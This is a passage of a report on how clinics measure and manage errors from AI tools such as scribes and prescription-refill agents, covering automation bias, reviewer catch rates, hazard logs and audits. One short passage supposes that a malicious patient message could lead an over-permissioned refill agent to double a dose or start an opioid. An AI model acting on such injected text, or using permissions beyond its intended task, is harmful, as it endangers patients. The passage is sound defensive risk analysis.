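When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was right 20% of the time, the middle group 25% and the very experienced group 45.5%. Some of these mistakes probably had nothing to do with the suggestion, since the radiologists also erred on about a fifth of the cases where it was correct, but such mistakes cannot explain most of the least experienced group's drop from 80% to 20%.

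A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look at 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI wrongly marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm. For those scans, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

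Experience helped in both studies, though the very experienced mammogram readers still misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. In the aneurysm study, each group produced only 30 readings with a wrong suggestion, so one expert who was unusually unwilling to follow the AI could have noticeably changed a group's result. A clinic should still hesitate to assign review to its most junior staff just because their time is cheapest.

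Training physicians in how AI works may not be enough to keep its errors from misleading them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, includes a trial in which erroneous advice misled physicians who had received such training. Sánchez treats evidence from single studies and simulated reading experiments as a signal that needs further testing, and it is reasonable to read the mammogram figures the same way.

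Reviewers can also form their own view before they look at the AI's. Sánchez includes this step in his description of well-calibrated reliance, which he presents as a conceptual framework with no demonstrated effect on patients. Deciding first also removes most of the time saving, because a prescriber who decides every renewal before seeing the tool's decision does the work the clinic bought the tool to do. The method therefore suits a small number of high-risk cases.

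### Two rounds of review in dictated notes

*For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes, reports a much larger effect from human review, which reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These numbers are correct, but they come from a process that few users of AI scribes have.

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 physicians had dictated at two American health care organisations in 2016. Speech-recognition software typed each note, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared all three versions with their own careful transcript of the recording. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly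 change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's future care.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors. The physicians then removed about half of the 41 that remained. These are net figures, since reviewers can also add errors. A clinic whose doctors sign AI-drafted notes has only physician review, so it should expect a catch rate closer to 50% than to 90%.

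The transcriptionists had the advantage that editing was their job and they could listen to the recording. The software also made so many mistakes, about 7 in every 100 words, that nobody could have assumed a note was correct. The physicians received edited text that still contained the harder errors. A doctor who reviews an AI scribe's note may have to rely on memory, because some products delete the recording.

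Physicians remember less the longer they wait to sign a note. Half of their signatures came more than 23 hours after the note was ready, and one came 146 days after. Colleagues could read the unsigned notes, so the signature did not ensure that a physician had reviewed a note before others read it.

Some physicians seem to have barely read the notes they signed. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a blank with question marks for the physician to fill in. Zhou and colleagues found 16 signed notes that still had these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant.

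Emergency doctors often dictate notes and correct the text themselves, without a transcriptionist. In an earlier study of such notes, cited in Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, 15% contained at least one critical error. That is about twice the 7.8% in signed notes that a transcriptionist had edited, though the two studies defined serious errors differently.

### Newer evidence on scribes and patient messages

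AI scribes make different mistakes from dictation software because they summarise the conversation and have to decide what to leave out. O'Kane and colleagues report that scribes invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in their notes and omitted clinically relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Evaluators judged that 44% of the invented sentences and 16.7% of the omissions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. At these rates, roughly one in three 50-sentence notes would contain an invention that could change diagnosis or treatment. O'Kane and colleagues have low confidence in the evidence on accuracy. Their search ended in December 2025, so current products may do better.

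Clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing notes. A doctor who spends 30 seconds on each note is doing a quite different review from the one in the simulations.

Research on AI-drafted replies to patients has mostly measured how much staff use and edit the drafts. The drafts often missed the clinical context in a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026). Physicians estimate that drafts save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), but a draft that needs heavy editing can take longer than writing from scratch. Doctors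 in a hurry therefore have a reason to leave mediocre drafts unedited.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) tracked 75 staff at a large health system in New York City through the audit logs of its record system. The staff used only 19.4% of the AI drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave staff more text to review. A clinic that can limit drafting to messages that need an answer could spend the time saved on checking the replies that patients will read.

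*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots edited nearly all the drafts they sent. A high edit rate doesn't show that clinicians caught the errors, since the physicians studied by Biro and colleagues also made many edits that left the error in place. Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which drafts were wrong, and studies of live use rarely establish that.

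### Why omissions and rare errors get past reviewers

A reviewer who knows the medicine may notice a wrong dose because it is visible on the page. A missing allergy is harder to notice because the reviewer has to think of allergies without a prompt and then look for them somewhere else.

In one of the dictations Zhou and colleagues studied, a physician prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours *as needed* for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician corrected the sentence. It still read like a normal prescription, but it now meant that the patient should take an opioid around the clock. Deletions made up 34.7% of all errors in the software's output and 40.5% of those in the signed notes, so reviewers removed them somewhat less thoroughly than other errors.

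The best remedy is to give the reviewer something to compare the output with. For the refill tool, the screen could show the latest kidney test, current dose, known allergies and last visit date next to each proposed renewal. These should come from the record, not the tool's own summary. For a scribe's note, the doctor could keep a short list of points to check for, such as medication changes and the warning signs the patient should watch for.

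Rare errors are also hard to catch because reviewers can stop expecting them. At an error rate of 2%, a prescriber sees 49 correct renewals for every wrong one, and after a few hundred it is natural to expect the next one to be correct too. Biro and colleagues suspect something similar happened in their study, since most of the drafts were sound and people grow more complacent as automation becomes more reliable.

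If reviewers become less careful as errors become rarer, a better tool can make review less effective. Suppose the vendor halves the refill tool's error rate, from 10 wrong renewals a week to 5. If the catch rate stays at 0.6, full review reduces the number that remain from 4 to 2. If the prescribers relax and the catch rate falls to 0.3, 3.5 remain, so patients gain little even though the vendor's figures show a large improvement.

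Selective review may help here. Of the 100 renewals that the clinic's rule selects, 7 are wrong. An error rate of about 1 in 14 gives reviewers more reason to stay alert than a rate of 1 in 50.

Clinics should not plan on reviewers catching nearly every error. Zhou and colleagues had two trained people independently mark errors in the same notes. Each missed about 22% of the errors the other found, even though finding errors was their only task. Most of the errors that only one of them found were minor.

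### Lessons from aviation automation

Pilots have worked with reliable automation for decades. Ong, Merle and colleagues, who include eye doctors and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, describe an "automation paradox" in *Flight rules for clinical AI*. Automation erodes pilots' skills and awareness, which creates a need for more automation. The pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed in San Francisco in 2013, were relying on the automatic throttle to control the aircraft's speed and had not realised that they had set it up wrongly. The aircraft became too slow to stay in the air.

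To keep pilots actively involved, airlines now require them to record their altitude, fuel and time to destination at regular intervals and compare them with the flight plan. A clinic could copy this by asking the prescriber to enter the date of the last kidney test before releasing a renewal. This takes a few seconds and forces the prescriber to open the chart, though people can learn to do that without thinking as well.

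Pilots also fly by hand when conditions are easy, so they can still do it when conditions are bad. Ong and colleagues suggest that clinicians should likewise do a minimum amount of work without AI. Their evidence includes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After AI assistance became routine, the share of unassisted examinations that found such a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. At the refill clinic, prescribers who regularly handle some renewals without AI could also take over if the tool had to be switched off.

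Ong and colleagues also recommend simulations in which the AI fails. The clinic could add incorrect renewals for fictitious patients to the review queue, block their transmission to the pharmacy, and count how many its prescribers catch. This would give the clinic its own value for c instead of one taken from radiologists in a laboratory. A single round gives only a rough estimate. If prescribers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 0.6, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones and include omissions, because obvious mistakes would inflate the estimate.

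The comparison with aviation is imperfect. Pilots may not use an automatic landing system in crosswinds above its stated limit. Generative AI has no such clear boundary and can give a confident answer to a question it has misinterpreted. Ong and colleagues also point out that aircraft are standardised and patients are not, and they treat aviation as a source of principles rather than a model to copy.

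### Errors that reviewers introduce

A reviewer can also change a correct output into a wrong one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, warns that oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases.

In the mammogram experiment, 28 of the 40 suggestions in the main set were correct (70%). The least experienced radiologists corrected on average about 2 of the 12 wrong suggestions but departed from nearly 6 of the 28 correct ones. They got about 62% of the cases right, fewer than if they had copied every suggestion. The very experienced group corrected between 5 and 6 wrong suggestions and departed from about 5 correct ones, so their review left the total almost unchanged. Grading a mammogram is harder than checking a prescription, so the clinic's prescribers should wrongly change far fewer correct outputs.

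To include such errors in the formula, the clinic multiplies the number of correct outputs that staff review by the share they wrongly change, and adds the result to the remaining errors. The table assumes that the catch rate is 0.6 and that prescribers wrongly change 1% of the correct renewals they review.

| Weekly review | Hours | Tool errors left | Errors reviewers add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
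| None | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Random 20% | 3.3 | 8.8 | 1.0 | 9.8 |
| 20% chosen by the rule | 3.3 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 6.7 |
| All 500 | 16.7 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 8.9 |

On these assumptions, full review costs five times as much as selective review and leaves more errors. It would leave fewer only if prescribers wrongly changed less than about 0.45% of the correct renewals. If they wrongly change more than 1.2%, full review creates more errors than it removes.

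Some errors do more harm than others, but the totals count them all equally. If a prescriber refuses a correct renewal of a skin cream, the patient will probably phone and get it a few days late, whereas a patient may bleed if the tool renews a blood thinner at the wrong dose. Some wrongful refusals are dangerous too, for example if a patient with epilepsy runs out of medicine.

The clinic can reduce these added errors with little extra work by having a second prescriber check every refusal or change before it takes effect. In the example with full review, that means checking about 11 renewals a week. The second prescriber should see the reason for each refusal or change, because without it they have no basis for disagreeing.

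### Choosing which outputs to review

If staff cannot review everything well, the clinic has to decide what they should review. The rule with the highest r removes the most errors, but the clinic may care more about the severity of errors than their number. Suppose 100 of the weekly renewals are for high-risk medicines and contain 2 of the 10 errors. If prescribers review all 100, 8.8 errors remain, the same as if they reviewed a random 20% of renewals. But only 0.8 of the remaining errors involve high-risk medicines, compared with almost 1.8 under random review. A list of high-risk drugs is also easy to write down and test.

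Another criterion is *reversibility*. If a mail-order pharmacy will post a renewal in two days, staff can check it the next morning and still cancel it, but they have to check it first if the patient will collect the medicine within the hour. They also have to check messages with medical advice before sending them. The clinic can combine the two criteria and always require approval before releasing outputs whose errors would be both serious and hard to reverse.

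Some products attach a *confidence score* to each output, and the clinic could review the outputs with the lowest scores. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes, for example, prostate MRI software that sends uncertain inputs to manual review. Staff using it are also supposed to escalate a case to a radiologist if the image is poor or the output does not seem to fit the scan, and to record why.

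A clinic should use a vendor's confidence score only after checking it on local cases, because a model can give a wrong answer a high score. If the refill tool has no record of a patient's kidney disease, the disease will not lower its score. The clinic can sort the 2,000 renewals from its silent trial by score and count the errors in the lowest fifth. The score is useful if that fifth contains 28 of the 40 errors, but if it contains about 8, a random sample of the same size would catch about as many. Staff should repeat the check when the vendor updates the model, since the same score may then correspond to a different error rate.

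The clinic could also have a second model check the outputs and pass the doubtful ones to a person. This idea is older than today's language models. The project behind the dictation study also developed software to find speech-recognition errors in notes, according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2019).

A second model helps only insofar as its mistakes differ from the first model's. Two products may run on the same underlying language model, and even two different models will both overlook information that is missing from the chart they read. The silent trial can measure how useful the combination is. If the second model flags 28 of the 40 errors along with 372 correct renewals, it has selected 20% of the outputs, containing 70% of the errors, as in the example. Also showing the prescriber what looks wrong may raise the catch rate, or lower it if prescribers check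 only that point.

Any rule the clinic chooses will miss some errors. In the example, 3 of the 400 renewals that nobody reads each week are wrong. The clinic would have to sample those renewals from time to time to find out whether the number of errors has grown.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

A commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen (2026) sets out what a reviewer needs to protect patients. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists the four conditions as knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* gives much the same list in more abstract terms, such as "cognitive space" for time. The commentary argues that oversight requires these conditions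 but does not measure how much each one contributes, which the formula gives a way to estimate.

*Knowledge* mainly affects c. A prescriber who knows that the refill tool cannot read scanned hospital letters will check those letters for recent changes in treatment. If this raised the catch rate from 0.6 to 0.7, full review would leave 3 errors a week instead of 4. Knowledge also affects r when the clinic reviews selectively, because writing a good selection rule requires knowing where the tool tends to fail.

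The time available for review affects both r and the catch rate. If prescribers open only 400 of the 500 renewals before the rest go out, and the errors are spread evenly, r falls to 0.8 and 5.2 errors remain. If they rush through all 500 and the catch rate drops to 0.4, 6 errors remain. In that case, the clinic would do better to have them read fewer renewals properly and skip those for low-risk medicines.

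*Authority* affects c, because a reviewer who notices an error but cannot correct it has not caught it. Suppose a nurse reviews the renewals and notices 6 of the 10 errors, but has to persuade a busy doctor each time and gives up on 2 of them. The effective catch rate is then 0.4. Gaube and colleagues warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Review of this kind protects the vendor or the clinic more than the patient. The clinic can let the nurse put any renewal on hold without asking permission, and require the doctor to give a reason for releasing it.

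*Ability to intervene* affects r when the clinic cannot intercept some outputs. If the vendor's servers send out 100 of the weekly renewals without passing them through the review queue, and those renewals contain 2 of the 10 errors, r cannot exceed 0.8 however diligent the prescribers are. Ability to intervene affects c when the reviewer sees the error too late. If prescribers notice 6 errors the next morning but can cancel only 3 of those renewals, the effective catch rate, counting only errors stopped before they reach patients, is 0.3.

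## Recording the risk that remains

The clinic with the refill tool will let some wrong renewals through however carefully its prescribers review them, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. A clinic can record such decisions in a *hazard log*, a maintained list of the ways a system could harm patients. Each entry gives the causes, the controls, the remaining risk and the person who accepted it.

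### From a hazard to a signed decision

Each entry needs to describe a specific failure, such as "the tool renews a blood thinner at a dose too high for the patient's kidneys." An entry such as "the AI may make mistakes" is useless because nobody can estimate how often it will happen or test a control against it. The entry also needs a specific cause, because the right control depends on it. Having staff type scanned results into the chart could help if the tool lacked the latest kidney test because it arrived in a scanned letter, but not if the tool had the result and applied the wrong dosing rule.

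The clinic then rates the severity and likelihood of the harm as if it had no controls. Patients come to harm less often than the tool errs, since most people who take a slightly excessive dose do not bleed. The estimate therefore has two parts:

harms per year = wrong renewals per year × chance that one wrong renewal causes harm

A silent trial can supply the first number. The second is usually a pharmacist's or doctor's judgement, and the clinic should label it as one.

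Next, the clinic lists each control with the evidence that it works, and rates the risk again. It can grade that evidence with the four labels in *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), which classes the technical safeguards an organisation needs as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. The last label is for a safeguard that exists but nobody has evaluated, such as an alert in the record system that the clinic has never tried on the tool's renewals. The clinic should not lower its risk rating because of such an alert. A test result also stops counting once the version or the conditions change. Cuneo and colleagues illustrate their framework with a fictional bank and have not tested it, but a clinic can adopt the labels with almost no effort.

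Finally, a named person accepts the remaining risk, restricts the tool or refuses to use it. Ngwu (2026), in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, argues that every tool needs a named clinical owner, and that oversight works only if someone has the information and authority to act. A manager who can sign the log but cannot switch off the tool would lack that authority. In a small practice, the owner may be one of the doctors. Depending on the law and the contract, signing may also affect who is liable for later harm.

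### Standards for the vendor and for the clinic

This method comes from medical device engineering. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for device manufacturers, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. The manufacturer has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, reduce the risks, judge those that remain and tell users about the significant ones. The standard also ranks controls. A manufacturer should first make the design safer, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings, instructions and training last. An instruction to check every output before signing belongs to that last and weakest type.

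ISO 14971 covers medical devices, so a vendor whose scribe or refill tool does not count as one may have no such file. The standard also leaves out the clinic's work. England has one standard for manufacturers of health IT systems, DCB0129, and another for the organisations that deploy them, including hospital trusts and primary care, DCB0160 (NHS England, *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*). The manufacturer must keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. It must also give the organisation receiving the product its clinical safety case report, which explains why it considers the system safe enough (Safehand, *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 1*, 2025). According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety* page, suppliers must make these documents good enough for the buyer to make its own informed risk assessment.

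The buyer needs its own assessment. Safehand, which trains safety officers, points out that the manufacturer's safety officer may be registered abroad. It doubts that someone with no knowledge of the NHS can judge safety there.

Health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions of both standards, according to NHS England's supporting information. This is a weaker duty than having to comply, although NHS England calls the standards mandatory on its consultation page. Since July 2025, the law has allowed a full duty to comply, and since February 2026 it has allowed that duty to cover IT providers. NHS England expects future revisions of the standards to use these powers.

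Those revisions are still some way from completion. The current versions date from 2018, and the public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. In 11 focus groups held beforehand, participants wanted to keep the standards but identified AI governance as a critical gap and asked for stronger monitoring after deployment. DCB0160 gives English clinics little guidance on a model that changes with every update, even if they follow the standard fully.

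The United States has a voluntary counterpart, the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Item MANAGE 1.4 calls for organisations to document the unmitigated risks to those who acquire an AI system and to its end users. A clinic that buys a tool is an acquirer, so it can ask the vendor for this document, though the framework does not require the vendor to provide it. The clinic can also apply the item itself and tell its prescribers which errors the tool still makes.

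### Hazards that pass from the vendor's file to the clinic's

The clinic should not copy the vendor's file into its own log. For some hazards it only has to confirm that the vendor's control works locally, while for others it has to supply the control itself. The vendor's file will also lack hazards that come from the clinic's own staffing and records. For the refill tool, the division might look like this:

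| Hazard | In the vendor's file | In the clinic's log |
|---|---|---|
| A patient sends the same request twice and gets two prescriptions | Software blocks duplicates | A test of the block with the clinic's own record system |
| The tool overlooks a result in a scanned letter | A warning to users | The hazard, and a control that the clinic provides |
| A prescriber approves a wrong renewal | "The user checks the output" | Who checks, how long they have and how many errors they catch |
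| Renewals wait unread over a holiday weekend | Nothing | The whole entry |

The third row can lead a clinic to count the same control twice. The NHS template for a hazard log has columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls", and Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* (2025) reports that people interpret both terms in many different ways. Suppose the refill vendor knows that its tool makes 10 wrong renewals a week, assumes that prescribers will catch 60%, and gives the remaining risk as 4. If the clinic takes 4 as its initial risk and then deducts 60% for its prescribers' review, it records 1.6, even though the vendor had already deducted that review. To avoid this, the clinic has to ask which controls the vendor's figure already includes.

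### Rating what the tool could do

The first rating should reflect everything the tool's permissions and connections allow, even if the vendor intends it to do much less. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe et al., 2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, calls this *effective autonomy*. It covers any action an agent could plausibly take through its tools, credentials and network connections if a control failed or someone compromised the system, whereas *nominal autonomy* covers only the actions in the planned workflow.

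Suppose the vendor designed the refill tool to repeat existing prescriptions, but the tool runs under an account that can write any prescription. A confusing or malicious message from a patient might then lead it to double a dose or start an opioid. A clinic that rates only the planned workflow will not record this risk. Once the clinic has recorded it, the best control is often to restrict the account so that it can only repeat a current medicine at its current dose. Instructing the tool not to start new medicines is weaker, because the tool might misinterpret the instruction. Cuneo and colleagues likewise recommend enforcing important prohibitions, where feasible, in a way that does not depend on the agent's interpretation.

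VITAL also turns the first rating into a score:

R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

A runs from 1, for a tool that only retrieves text, to 10, for one that changes its own decision rules. The other three factors start at 1 and rise as errors become harder to undo, harder to explain and more dangerous to patients. The refill tool carries out bounded actions by itself, so A is 7. If its renewals are partly reversible (1.25), its reasoning is partly explainable (1.25) and it affects patient care directly (3), R is about 33. That score is in the second-highest category, "very high", but VITAL's minimum rule puts any tool with direct patient impact and an A of 7 or more in the top category, "critical".

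Suppose the clinic reasons that a prescriber will approve every renewal, so the tool only advises and its outputs are easy to reverse. A drops to 5 and R to about 19, which rates as "high" until the minimum rule raises it to "very high". The clinic has lowered the rating without showing that the prescribers catch errors. Burugupalli and colleagues rule this out by treating human review as a control, which an organisation validates as part of the workflow and counts only after the first rating.

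A clinic should use VITAL's principle but be wary of its arithmetic. Burugupalli and colleagues, several of whom work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA or the research company IQVIA, drew on 113 sources and 18 expert interviews. They call the multipliers illustrative and chose the values to spread cases across the categories. Nobody has shown that two assessors would give the same tool the same score, and using VITAL in another field would require new thresholds.

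### Facts the clinic needs from the vendor

Some of the facts in a good entry can come only from the vendor, who may not have measured them or may not want to share them.

The first is the error rate in different groups of patients. Suppose 50 of the 500 weekly requests come from people with kidney disease, and those 50 contain 4 of the 10 errors. The tool is then wrong on 8% of requests from patients with kidney disease and about 1.3% of the rest, while the vendor's brochure gives 2%. A clinic that knew this could remove 40% of the tool's errors by sending those 50 requests, a tenth of the total, to staff.

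For tools that issue a finding, the clinic also needs to know the threshold and the population in which the vendor chose it. Ngwu warns that a threshold from a specialist referral centre may produce too many false alarms in primary care. His example is software that checks electrocardiograms for signs of a weak heart. Suppose it flags 90% of patients who have the condition and 10% of those who do not. In a hospital clinic where 20% of patients have the condition, about 69% of flagged patients will be true cases. In a general practice where 2% have it, that share falls to about 16%, and the practice will send about five healthy people for a heart scan for every patient with the condition.

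The version number matters because all the other evidence applies to that version. Ngwu recommends that the institution keep its own record of the deployed version instead of relying on the vendor's. The clinic should also ask the vendor about known failures, such as document types the tool cannot read, and about other customers' complaints.

If the vendor does not answer, the clinic can write "unknown" in the entry and rate the risk without assuming a favourable answer. The clinic's silent trial may provide some of the missing information. Of the 2,000 requests in the refill trial, about 200 would come from patients with kidney disease and contain about 16 errors, which is enough to estimate a rough error rate, but the trial would reveal almost nothing about a group with only 10 or 20 requests.

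### Model cards and the HTI-5 rule

For a short time, US rules gave clinics a right to some of this information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the federal requirements for certified electronic record systems. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having such a system, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). An earlier rule, HTI-1, required developers of these systems to provide "source attributes" by the end of 2024. These attributes form a *model card*, a short description of what an AI model is for and how its developer built it. They include the tool's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians*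 (2024) encouraged clinicians to ask their leadership and developers to show them the source attributes.

The duty covered only predictive tools that a developer supplied as part of certified health IT, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026). A refill tool that a clinic bought separately from another company could fall outside it.

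In December 2025, ONC proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would drop the model-card requirement. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. After receiving more than 6,400 comments, ONC removed 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, but it still dropped the model-card requirement. The final rule is dated 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. The rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. It ends annual reviews of the related documentation as well, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

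One of ONC's reasons was that developers had reported little engagement from most clinical users. This is a weak reason to remove the cards, because the developers pay to produce them and busy doctors are the wrong readers to count. The only person in a hospital who needs the card may be a safety officer who reads it once per version and uses it to write the log.

The final rule does not stop a vendor from publishing model cards, and a clinic that has access to them should save copies before they disappear. After that, the clinic will depend on what it can get into the contract.

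### A hazard-log entry for the refill tool

The entry below concerns blood thinners whose dose depends on kidney function. In the clinic's four-week silent trial, the tool handled 80 renewal requests for these medicines and got 3 wrong, each time because the latest kidney result was in a scanned letter. At that rate, there would be 39 wrong renewals a year.

The clinic rates likelihood from 1 to 5. Level 1 means less than once in 25 years, level 2 once in 5 to 25 years, level 3 once in 1 to 5 years, level 4 at least once a year and level 5 at least once a month. For a harm that could kill, the clinic's policy allows the medical director to accept levels 1 and 2, but at level 3 or above the clinic must restrict the tool or stop using it. These figures and rules are invented.

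| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool renews a blood thinner at a dose too high for the patient's kidneys |
| Cause | The latest kidney result is in a scanned hospital letter, which the tool cannot read |
| Possible harm | Serious bleeding or death (severity 5 of 5) |
| Version and permissions | Version 3.1; the vendor's standard account can send any renewal |
| Risk before controls | 39 wrong renewals a year; the pharmacist estimates that 1 in 100 causes a serious bleed, or one bleed in 2.6 years (level 3) |
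| Control 1 | A draft-only account holds these renewals. The system held all 20 test requests. Sufficient for version 3.1 |
| Control 2 | A prescriber reads the chart and recent letters before release. Prescribers caught 12 of 20 planted errors of this type, a catch rate of 0.6 (range 0.4 to 0.8). Partially sufficient |
| Control 3 | Staff type kidney results from letters into the chart. Not yet demonstrated, so no credit |
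| Risk after controls | About 16 wrong renewals a year, or one serious bleed in 6 years (level 2); at a catch rate of 0.4, one in 4 years (level 3) |
| Unknown | The vendor has not supplied an error rate for patients with kidney disease |
| Decision | Restrict. Staff handle requests from patients who have kidney disease or were in hospital in the past six months. The tool drafts the rest |
| Accepted by | The medical director, by name, 1 December 2026 |
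| Review date | 1 March 2027 |
| Reopen at once if | The vendor changes the model or how it reads documents; the account gains permissions; a patient bleeds after a wrong renewal; a new test puts the catch rate below 0.5; prescribers get less time for review |

The medical director restricts the tool because the risk would return to level 3 if the catch rate were at the low end of its range. The restriction addresses the cause of the errors, since patients who have recently been in hospital are the most likely to have a result in a scanned letter. It does not lower the risk rating because nobody has measured how many errors it removes.

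This entry is based on only three errors, so the true number of errors before controls could be anywhere from about 8 to 114 a year. That range is wider than the one for the catch rate, and it is a good reason to review the entry after three months instead of a year.

The planted errors also have to match the hazard, because prescribers may catch far fewer errors when the crucial number is in a letter that the review screen does not show. Burugupalli and colleagues likewise argue about agents in general that a reviewer at the end of the process may reject an implausible result but be unable to detect that the software failed to retrieve something earlier.

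### Crediting review without measuring it

The most common way to spoil such an entry is to replace the evidence for control 2 with the words "clinician reviews output" and then lower the rating. The words are compatible with almost any result:

| Assumed catch rate | Wrong renewals left per year | One serious bleed in | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (a hopeful guess) | 2 | 51 years | 1 |
| 0.6 (the clinic's own test) | 16 | 6 years | 2 |
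| 0.33 (physicians who edited message drafts) | 26 | 4 years | 3 |

The medical director could sign off on the remaining risk without hesitation if the estimate used the hopeful guess, but the clinic's policy would forbid accepting it if the estimate used the rate from the message-draft study.

A clinic that hasn't measured how well human review works tends to list it throughout the hazard log, because review can be given as the control for nearly every hazard. If 30 entries all depend on the same prescriber reading the same queue, a week of understaffing weakens all 30 at once, even though each entry still appears to have its own control. The clinic should also record what share of the outputs anyone opens, since the catch rate applies only to those.

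Measuring the catch rate takes little time compared with the review itself. Checking 20 planted errors at two minutes each takes 40 minutes of prescribers' time, and writing them takes a pharmacist a few hours. A practice that cannot manage this could use a low published catch rate and record that it was not measured locally, or assume that review catches nothing and see whether it would still accept the risk.

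## Auditing outputs after the fact

The clinic based its hazard-log entry for blood thinners on three errors from a four-week trial. To test that estimate, it has to keep checking renewals once the tool is in use. It can use an *audit sample*, a set of past outputs that staff choose by a stated rule and check against a reference judgement (a careful decision about what the right output would have been). Staff use the audit to estimate how often the tool is wrong, including on outputs that nobody read at the time, whereas they use retrospective review to find individual errors they can still undo.

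### The records an audit needs

For each output in the sample, the auditor needs five records:

| Record | What it is for | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| The input as the tool read it | Separates missing information from bad reasoning | The vendor, if the tool runs on its servers |
| The output, including refusals and failed runs | Gives the auditor something to judge | The vendor and, in part, the clinic |
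| The tool's version and settings | Ties the result to one product | The vendor |
| What the clinician did, and when | Shows whether review caught the error | The clinic |
| A reference judgement | Decides whether the output was right | Nobody, until the clinic produces it |

Auditors need the stored input because charts change. If the refill tool renewed a prescription on Monday and a kidney result arrived on Tuesday, an auditor who opens the chart on Friday may count the renewal as an error because of a result that did not yet exist on Monday.

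A vendor may show the clinic only the final decision and withhold the input, the version history and any confidence scores, or it may not store them at all. The clinic's right to this information depends mostly on its contract. If the vendor will not attach a version number to each output, the clinic can at least ask for the update dates and match them to its own records.

Scans that an AI tool fails to process are easy to overlook. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) examined 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals that used a commercial detector of brain bleeding, but they did not record how many scans the software had failed to process. A clinic can find such failures by comparing its own list of requests with the tool's log. According to *State of the AI*, the Mayo Clinic monitors each step an image passes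 through in software it built itself, starting with the router that selects which programs should read the image. A hospital that bought a closed product can usually monitor only its inputs and outputs.

As in the silent trial, whoever makes the reference judgement should do so before seeing the tool's answer, since automation bias affects auditors too. Flanders and colleagues used the radiologists' reports as their reference, but the radiologists could see the software's result when they dictated them. If the software missed a bleed and the radiologist then missed it too, the audit would count the software's answer as correct. Flanders and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which statisticians call *incorporation bias*.

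Some cases have no clear answer. Of the 1,726 reports that Flanders and colleagues reviewed by hand, 236 (14%) were too ambiguous or incomplete to classify, and the researchers left them out. A clinic should count such cases separately. If an audit of 300 renewals finds 6 errors and 12 unclear cases, the error rate in the sample is between 2% and 6%.

### The survey of hospital audit trails

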